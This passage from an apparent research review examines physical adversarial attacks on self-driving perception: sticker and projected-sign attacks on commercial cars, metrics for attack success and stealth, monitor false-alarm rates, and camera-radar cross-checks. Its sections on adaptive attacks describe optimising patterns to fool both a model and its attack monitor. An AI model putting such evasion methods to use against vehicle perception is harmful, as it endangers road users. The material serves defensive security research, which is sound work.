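Zhang and Yang (2024) observe in *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* that researchers often evaluate detectors as if the camera had captured the scene accurately and completely. Component tests of attacks drop this assumption but usually still treat every wrong answer as equally important. In a car, an error may have no effect because the software combines several frames or because the car is already too close to react.

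*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined stop-sign hiding attacks in the whole driving system and found two weaknesses in their design. One was the choice of sign sizes in the optimisation. A car approaching at a steady speed spends most of its time far from the sign, when the sign is small in the image. If a program draws sizes evenly between 25 and 90 pixels, only 38% of its examples are below 50 pixels. But as the car approaches and the sign grows from 25 to 90 pixels, it is below 50 pixels for 69% of the time.

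The other weakness was the lack of a model of the car and its control software. A car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) and braking at 4 m/s² needs about 22 metres to stop. A hiding attack that works until the car is 20 metres away can therefore make it overrun the stop line, even if the detector detects the sign in every remaining frame. With both weaknesses addressed, the redesigned attack increased the rate of traffic violations by around 70%. An attack can thus look weaker or stronger in a system test than in a component test.

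### Sticker attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs. Later tests on commercial cars also tended to involve a single car model, but Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which was presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. A different Wang led the infrared LED experiments.

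The four cars tested were 2023 or 2024 models. The paper lists five candidates, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but does not identify the four, under an agreement between the researchers and the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs.

The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests: *Robust Physical Perturbations* (RP2), *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB) and *Fooling the Eyes* (FTE). The original code was not public, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original authors. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE closely matched their published success rates, while the rebuilt SIB reached 84.5%, compared with 60.5% for the original. They computed each attack pattern on YOLO v5 and on Faster R-CNN, then printed the patterns as stickers and put them on real signs.

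The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove past it at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign. Every car showed every clean sign in all three runs.

The tests covered all 30 combinations of three attacks, two source models and five pairings of car and sign. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, which involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the original rates are mostly averages over frames. A car that needs to classify the sign correctly in only a few frames would produce a lower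 attack success rate even if its model were equally vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues write that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its three runs never differed, but an exact binomial interval can be calculated without any variation. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Since runs of the same combination always agreed, the 90 runs provide little more information than 30 would. Two successes in 30 are compatible with an overall success rate of about 1% to 22%.

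The researchers estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is better read as a rough upper limit, because they counted sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and assumed that every model of a brand uses the same recogniser.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove on past the sign's position, three of the four cars behaved in every run as if it were still there. In what the researchers call spatial memorisation, the car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking drops a hidden object within about three seconds.

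For a car with such a memory, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because one moment of correct detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. A creating attack needs only one moment of success. Wang and colleagues turn this into two measures, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for creating, which they call appearing. They divide the detection distance $d$ into $n$ equal segments and measure the average success rate per frame in each, $h_i$ for hiding and $a_i$ for creating. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $m = d/(vt)$ chances to do so, and

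$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^{\,m/n}$$

If both attacks succeed in half the frames of every segment and the car has five chances to memorise the sign, SysHA is $0.5^5$, or about 3%, while SysAA is about 97%. The researchers prove that creating a sign is never harder than hiding one when the success rates per frame are equal and the car has at least one full chance to memorise the sign ($m \geq 1$).

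The printed attacks were then tested outdoors on research object detectors, at distances up to 30 metres. The values in the transfer columns are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | Successful runs on the four cars | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 3 of 30 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 3 of 30 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
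| FTE | 0 of 30 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. This weakness at close range shows up in SysHA but not in the average. Comparisons between attacks can also reverse when success is measured by SysHA and SysAA instead of per frame. In white-box tests, SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as its creating attack, but SysAA for the creating attack was 87.6%, almost twice SysHA for the hiding attack. A refinement that raised a creating attack's per-frame success by 22 percentage points raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

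These figures are calculated, and they depend on two things that the experiments did not settle. The first is the memorisation time, $t$. The shortest display tested was one second, so $t$ could be much less, and the researchers averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, RP2's SysHA is 15% if $t$ is one second but 2% if $t$ is half a second. The second is whether success in one segment is independent of success in the next, which the formula assumes by multiplying the rates. If success tends to persist through a whole drive, as it did on the real cars, SysHA underestimates how easy hiding is and SysAA overestimates how easy creating is.

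In the transfer results, RP2 and FTE surprisingly did better on SysHA against other detectors than against the ones they were computed for. This may be because some of the six detectors missed the sign even without an attack, especially from far away. The tables don't include baseline error rates for these distances, so this explanation is a guess.

Memorisation alone also does not explain the results on the cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled has it. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Differences between the commercial models and the research detectors may matter just as much.

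A later test gives some support to the prediction that creating attacks, which make a system detect an object that isn't there, are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to design posters that a car should mistake for a traffic sign. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past the posters ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. Ordinary prints of the same signs would have been a valuable control, since the phantom experiments showed that commercial systems also accept plain pictures of signs.

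When an attack changes one sign into another, the outcome depends on whether a new detection replaces the one the car remembers. If it does, the last detection of a speed-limit sign counts; otherwise, the attack has to succeed when the car first detects the sign. Wang and colleagues tested neither this nor remote attacks. A projector that can switch on for a single second would be well suited to a creating attack on a car that remembers signs, provided that the car accepts a projected sign.

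### Transformers and models that answer in words

Most of the detectors in these experiments are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local patterns. Newer studies have begun to include transformers, which compare distant parts of the picture directly. Wang and colleagues included two transformers, DETR and YOLOS, among their six transfer targets but reported only averages over all six. Zhang and colleagues included the transformer-based detector Co-DETR when they annotated their attacked street scenes. In the rainbow-band experiment, DETR lost fewer objects than the small YOLO models but more than Faster R-CNN, which is convolutional. These results do not point to a general advantage for either design.

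Attack success is also harder to measure for models that combine vision and language, because they return text instead of a label from a fixed list. Researchers have to decide in advance which answers count as wrong. An attack may also work with one wording of the question and fail with another, so a robustness test would need to vary the wording as well as the distance, light and camera. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call success across different wordings cross-prompt generalisation in their survey of adversarial attacks. *Phantom Menace*, a study by Lu, Chen and colleagues, applies physical sensor attacks to vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions into a robot's movements. The natural way to measure attack success on these models is a system test of whether the robot still completes its task.

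## How detectability is measured, by people and by machines

An attack that fools a model may still fail if a passer-by reports it or a program raises an alarm. Papers often call their attacks invisible, inaudible or stealthy, but these words can mean three different things: a bystander would not notice the signal itself, a person looking at the recorded picture would see nothing wrong, or an automatic monitor would not flag it.

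The same attack is often easy to detect by one measure and hard to detect by another. Ultrasound aimed at a camera's stabiliser may be inaudible but still blur the image enough for anyone to notice. An infrared pattern on a sign is also invisible to the eye, but the camera records it as coloured squares. Pedestrians could plainly see the patterns projected onto a stop sign, but SentiNet, a defence designed for stickers, missed them in at least 93% of frames. A monitor can also detect an attack that a person might miss, because electromagnetic interference disturbed a sensor's optically black pixels even when the coloured bands it produced were barely noticeable.

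Nobody examines the recorded picture while a self-driving car is making its decisions. Man and colleagues argue that limits on the size of the recorded change, which are common in work on image files, are irrelevant in this setting. The recorded picture matters more when a guard is watching a security camera or an investigator reviews footage after a crash.

### Measuring the change in a picture

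Most papers measure stealth by comparing the attacked picture $x'$ with a clean picture $x$. Guesmi and colleagues list three simple measures. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, and the other two are the $L_2$ distance and the maximum change:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j (x'_j-x_j)^2}, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_j |x'_j-x_j|$$

Neither the $L_2$ distance nor the maximum change takes account of where the changes are. In a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by one step out of 255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1,000, and hardly anyone would see it. Brightening a single block of 8 by 8 pixels by 125 steps gives the same distance and leaves an obvious bright square. The maximum change differs between these two cases, but it would also be 125 if only one stray pixel had changed by that much.

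The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. For each window it uses the average brightness $\mu$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ as a measure of contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, which shows how well the patterns match:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and a score of 1 means the windows are identical. Changes in brightness lower SSIM only slightly. If a lamp raises a window's average brightness from 100 to 150 and changes nothing else, the score is still about 0.92.

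LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs two pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Adversarial patterns are made to disturb this kind of feature, so LPIPS may rate one as a larger change than a person would.

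Colour difference is usually a distance in a colour space called CIELAB, which has one axis for lightness ($L$), one from green to red ($a$) and one from blue to yellow ($b$):

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{(\Delta L)^2+(\Delta a)^2+(\Delta b)^2}$$

Equal distances in this space correspond to differences that look roughly equal. A distance of about 2 is close to the smallest difference people notice between two plain patches placed side by side.

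### Why a small distance does not mean that a driver would miss it

All these measures need a clean reference picture, and one that matches exactly is hard to get outdoors. The light changes between two photographs, and a camera movement that shifts the image by a single pixel can make the $L_2$ distance large even though the pictures look the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, rejected reference-based measures for this reason and asked people to judge each picture on its own.

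Even a perfect reference image would show only what the camera recorded. A driver sees the sign directly, with eyes that respond to colour and brightness differently from a camera, and may also notice the projector, its beam or a flicker that no single frame contains. The measurement also depends on the choice of reference, such as the plain grey projection that Huang and Ling used.

The measures can also overstate how noticeable an attack is. A driver has no clean copy of the sign for comparison, and may miss a tint that is obvious when photographs of the clean and altered signs are side by side. Researchers have to test people to find out whether drivers notice an attack.

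### What a sound observer study needs

Observers should view the attack in person where possible, because an ordinary screen cannot reproduce infrared light or the glare of a laser. Neither the observers nor the person recording their answers should know which trials contain an attack. Some of the trials without an attack should include the same equipment, switched off or showing plain light. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether observers noticed the attack pattern or only the equipment.

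Viewing time in a study should match the situation being studied. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who first sees a sign from 50 metres away passes it 3.6 seconds later, and spends part of that time looking elsewhere. A person told to search for something odd will notice more than a driver would, so a study of drivers should give participants a driving task and ask about the sign afterwards.

The results should include misses and false alarms, because either figure alone can mislead. If $H$ is the share of attacked trials that people report as odd, and $F$ is the share of clean trials that they report as odd, a standard measure of how well they tell the two apart is

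$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Suppose one group reports 60% of attacked signs and 50% of clean ones. Its $d'$ is 0.25. A more cautious group that reports 20% and 10% has a $d'$ of 0.44, so it distinguishes the signs better although it reports far fewer attacks. Sample size matters as well. If none of 30 observers notices an attack, the true share who would notice could still be almost 10%.

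Few papers meet even part of this standard. In a survey of 48 physical attacks, Li and colleagues found 20 papers that described their attack as natural or stealthy. Eleven of these included no experiment to support the description, and only five reported tests with people.

They then ran their own study with 126 participants from a university campus. The participants viewed simulated pictures of vehicles on a screen, each for 2.5 seconds, and rated how natural each looked from 1 to 5. The 2,688 pictures covered five published attacks that change a vehicle's surface, clean vehicles, and vehicles with ordinary painted designs. At least ten people rated each picture. The most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for clean vehicles.

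People rated unaltered simulator pictures more than a point below the maximum, so a score of 2.77 would mean little without this control. Distance, viewing angle and brightness changed the ratings by up to about 35%, and they affected some attacks more than others. One attack looked more natural than another overall but less natural at ten metres, so a paper that tests stealth from only one position could rank the attacks wrongly.

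The study is limited as evidence about the attacks in the earlier sections because it tested printed or painted patterns rather than light or sound. Participants also knew that they were judging naturalness, so a low rating shows that a vehicle looked odd to someone who was asked about it. A driver might pass the same vehicle without noticing anything odd. The study therefore does not measure how often people would miss an attack.

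### What a monitor's false alarms add up to

For an automatic monitor, the true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame, a monitor would raise about 108 false alarms an hour on a camera that takes 30 frames a second, which is 108,000 frames an hour.

Since attacks are rare, almost all alarms would then be false. Let $\pi$ be the share of frames under attack, $t$ the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

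$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a car's camera records 30 frames per second, and its monitor flags 99% of attacked frames and 0.1% of clean ones. If the car meets one three-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor flags about 89 attacked frames and 108,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 1,200 is real. A driver would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a car that braked at every one would be dangerous.

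Published tests are usually too small to rule out such a false-alarm rate. One version of the rolling-shutter detector raised no false alarms in a test of 3,560 frames. Even if all of those frames had been clean, the result would be compatible with a rate of 0.08%, or about 91 false alarms an hour at 30 frames a second.

PercepGuard, the program that compares an object's label with its movement, makes one decision per tracked object and wrongly flags up to 5% of objects. The driving videos used to measure that rate contain 130,000 objects in just under 18 hours, or about 7,300 an hour. If PercepGuard checked all of them, it would raise up to about 370 false alarms an hour.

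### Combining several frames

A monitor can reduce false alarms by raising an alert only when several frames in a row look suspicious. If each clean frame has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors are independent, then at 30 frames per second, two false flags in a row occur about once every nine hours, and three in a row about once every 9,000 hours.

False alarms often persist, however, because a reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the same 108 alarms an hour come in about 11 runs averaging ten frames each. About nine of those runs last at least three frames, so waiting for three frames would barely help.

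Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, measured the benefit of combining frames on videos of traffic signs with stickers. Their basic detector brightens each picture and flags it if the classifier's label probabilities change too much. At the setting they chose for one classifier, it caught 80% of attacked pictures and wrongly flagged 19% of clean ones in the data used for calibration. The video version raises an alarm if at least half of the recent frames look suspicious. If single-frame decisions are independent and correct with probability $p>0.5$, they prove that the vote over $L$ frames is more accurate than a single decision whenever

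$$L>\frac{2\,[\ln 2-\ln(1-p)]}{(2p-1)^2}$$

This gives 10 frames for $p=0.9$ and 81 for $p=0.6$. The paper prints 4.69 and 40.24, which are half what the formula gives. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and voting over fewer frames often helps too.

Using 30 frames of real video instead of one reduced the detector's error rate on clean stop signs only from 12.6% to 9.6%. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in all the videos, a vote over 30 frames would have been wrong less than one time in a million.

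Voting can also make a weak detector worse. A rival method, built to find digital noise, recognised attacked speed-limit signs in 34% of single frames. Taking a majority vote over all the earlier frames in each video reduced its accuracy to 11.2%, because the wrong answer usually had the majority.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) points out that tracking software keeps an object through brief gaps in detection, so the paper counts an attack only if the attack lasts longer than those gaps. This is reasonable for attacks that hide an object. But some cars store a sign after detecting it for only a moment, so an attack that creates a false sign may succeed before the monitor has received enough frames to detect it, unless the car also waits before acting on the sign.

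### Testing a monitor against someone who knows about it

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the monitor and tries to defeat it. The researcher first adds the monitor's output to the attacker's objective,

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta\| + \mu_1 L_{\text{model}}(\Delta) + \mu_2 L_{\text{monitor}}(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to the video. The term $L_{\text{model}}$ is small when the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{monitor}}$ is small when the monitor accepts it. The search should cover only changes that the attacker can physically produce. Afterwards the researcher reports how many attempts both fooled the model and escaped the monitor, with the false-positive rate at the same setting.

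Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard in this way on driving videos. With their largest patch, an attacker who ignored PercepGuard changed the label in 92.9% of cases, and PercepGuard detected all of them. An adaptive attacker changed the label less often, in 87.6% of cases, but escaped detection in 14.3% of those, so 12.6% of all attempts changed the label undetected.

The monitor did much worse when the attacker could alter a larger area. In a simulated projection that could change anything in the picture except the sky, PercepGuard caught only 42.4% of successful attacks. The paper reports that 62.7% of all attempts both succeeded and escaped detection, but its own formula gives 50.8%. A projector strong enough to alter that much of the picture may be unrealistic.

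The paper's abstract also reports a 5% false-positive rate alongside a 99% detection rate against adaptive attacks. The 5% comes from real driving videos, but the 99% comes from a driving simulator, where PercepGuard wrongly flagged about 8% of clean tracks.

In physical tests, it caught every adaptive attack that fooled the object detector, but there were probably few of them. The attacks' success rates of 45.5% and 20% could come from as few as five successes in 11 attempts and one success in five attempts.

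Some researchers doubt that adaptive tests are always necessary. *AD²* (2026), which proposes a detector for systems that turn camera images directly into driving decisions, argues that adaptive attacks may require too much computation to work against a real-time system. That may hold for an attacker who has to compute a new signal for every frame, but the argument is less convincing for a projected pattern or a poster, which the attacker can prepare in advance.

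A monitor's detection rate also depends on which attacks it is tested against, because a monitor can miss an attack that merely lacks the feature it detects. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested NapGuard, which detects adversarial patches, on several printed attacks against pedestrian detectors, using 525 photographs of each. NapGuard flagged more than 350 photographs for some older attacks, whose patterns have sharp seams, but only one for the new attack, whose pattern avoids such seams.

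Consistency checks are harder to evade, but attackers have begun to design attacks that pass them. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues) uses pose estimation to find an object's parts and compares them with its label. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack that uses a pattern on an umbrella to fool drones that follow a target. The attack optimises the pattern against a tracker, an object detector and a pose estimator together so that their outputs agree. It also makes the target appear to shrink gradually, as if it were moving away at a plausible speed.

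Some monitors remain effective in adaptive tests. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), a monitor for models that label every pixel of a street scene detected nearly all attacks, even when the attacker had full access to it. However, these attacks altered image files directly and did not pass through a camera.

The table compares detectors from the earlier sections. It omits the sound attacks because neither Ji and colleagues nor the researchers who attacked drone gimbals measured how well a monitor would detect their attacks.

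| Detector | What it watches | Attacks covered | Missed attacks | False alarms | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | Image regions that decide the label | Stickers, hidden triggers | 3.8% on average; 93–100% for projections | 4.6% of clean images | Can forge the map of regions by altering the whole image |
| GhostBusters | A sign's context, surface, light and depth | Projected signs at night | 0.6% | None, with the threshold set on the test images | White-box attacks computed against its networks |
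| Rolling-shutter detector | Features in the object detector's first layer | Laser stripes added to frames | 7 to 32 in a test of 3,560 frames | Up to 11 in the same test | Not tried |
| Shape counter, moving car | Number of shapes on a sign | Infrared patterns | 25.3% | 3.4% of clean frames | Not tried |
| Optically black pixels | Variation in covered pixels | Electromagnetic interference | 0.9–4.2% | 0.9–4.2% of clean frames | Not tried |
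| PercepGuard | Shape and movement of an object's box | Changed labels | 0–0.4% for patches | Up to 5% of clean tracks | Tried; 1.3–14.3% missed for patches, 57.7% for a large projection |

The error rates cannot be used to rank the detectors, because false alarms are counted variously per image, sign, frame or track, and the attacks differ in strength. In half the rows, the researchers tested only attackers who did not try to evade detection, so those miss rates are best read as lower limits.

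### Whether other sensors can act as a check

A camera attack should be easier to detect if the car also has radar or lidar, but this depends on how the car combines the sensor data. In sensor fusion, one model usually merges camera and radar data into a single result. A cross-check keeps the two separate and raises an alarm when they conflict.

Recent evidence suggests that merging sensor data offers limited protection on its own. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five fusion models on recorded driving scenes. They added several kinds of blur to the front camera's pictures, some of it imitating the effect of sound on a stabiliser, and left the radar data intact. The table shows the results for vertical motion blur. The two object detectors are scored by mean average precision, where higher is better, and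 the three depth models by average error, where lower is better.

| Model | Task | No attack | 20-pixel blur | 80-pixel blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detecting objects | 0.363 | 0.290 | 0.272 |
| CRN | Detecting objects | 0.473 | 0.407 | 0.354 |
| RC-PDA | Estimating depth | 0.831 | 1.226 | 2.282 |
| Cam&mmWave | Estimating depth | 2.037 | 7.156 | 10.421 |
| DORN | Estimating depth | 2.384 | 4.870 | 10.325 |

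Zhou and colleagues write that even the weakest of these blurs reduced detection by about 20% and raised depth error by 251%. Both figures are for the worst-affected model in each task. The same blur raised RC-PDA's depth error by 48%. The weakest blur is also the most realistic, since the limit Bouzidi and colleagues give for a stabiliser's travel corresponds to 16 to 48 pixels in these images.

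The detectors' performance may have dropped more in the front view than their scores suggest. Under most of the strongest attacks, RADIANT scored about 0.27 and CRN about 0.35, whatever the type of blur. The cars in this dataset carry six cameras and only one was attacked, so objects seen by the other five probably kept the average up.

Attacks on the radar data had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered RADIANT's score only from 0.380 to 0.370. Zhou and colleagues explain that such models usually find objects in the camera picture first and then keep only the radar points that match them. The models may therefore miss a car that they don't find in the camera picture, even if the radar has registered it. The study did not include camera-only versions of the models, so it does not show how much the radar helped under attack.

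They propose comparing the two sensors directly. If the camera puts an object at distance $d_c$ and the radar at $d_r$, with uncertainties $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, their measure of disagreement is

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With distances of 40 and 25 metres and uncertainties of 2 and 0.5 metres, $e$ is about 6, which would be strong grounds for an alarm. A large value does not show which sensor is wrong, so they suggest also comparing each sensor with what earlier frames predicted. They have not tested any of this.

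PercepGuard provides some measured evidence for cross-checking. Its 99% detection rate in the simulator relied on the car's own speed and on lidar data about the object's relative speed. When the attacker falsified both the camera and lidar data, the rate fell only to 97.9%, but falsifying the camera and the car's speed sensor lowered it to 85.3%. With all three sensors under attack, it fell to 72.7%. The value of a cross-check depends on how independent its second source is. The car's own speed was harder to replace than the lidar data because the changing size of an object's bounding box already gives a rough idea of relative speed.

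Attackers can also target several sensors together. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one study in which every camera-and-lidar detector missed 3D-printed objects. In another, false lidar points defeated all eight algorithms, including some that also used a camera. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. They found no defences that account for consistency between sensors, and little testing in real conditions. Their own combined infrared and lidar attack exists only in simulation.

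A second sensor also has to measure the property that the attack falsifies. Radar or lidar could detect a car that blur has hidden from the camera. But when a pattern of light makes one speed limit look like another, the sign's position, size and distance stay the same, and neither sensor is designed to read the number on it.
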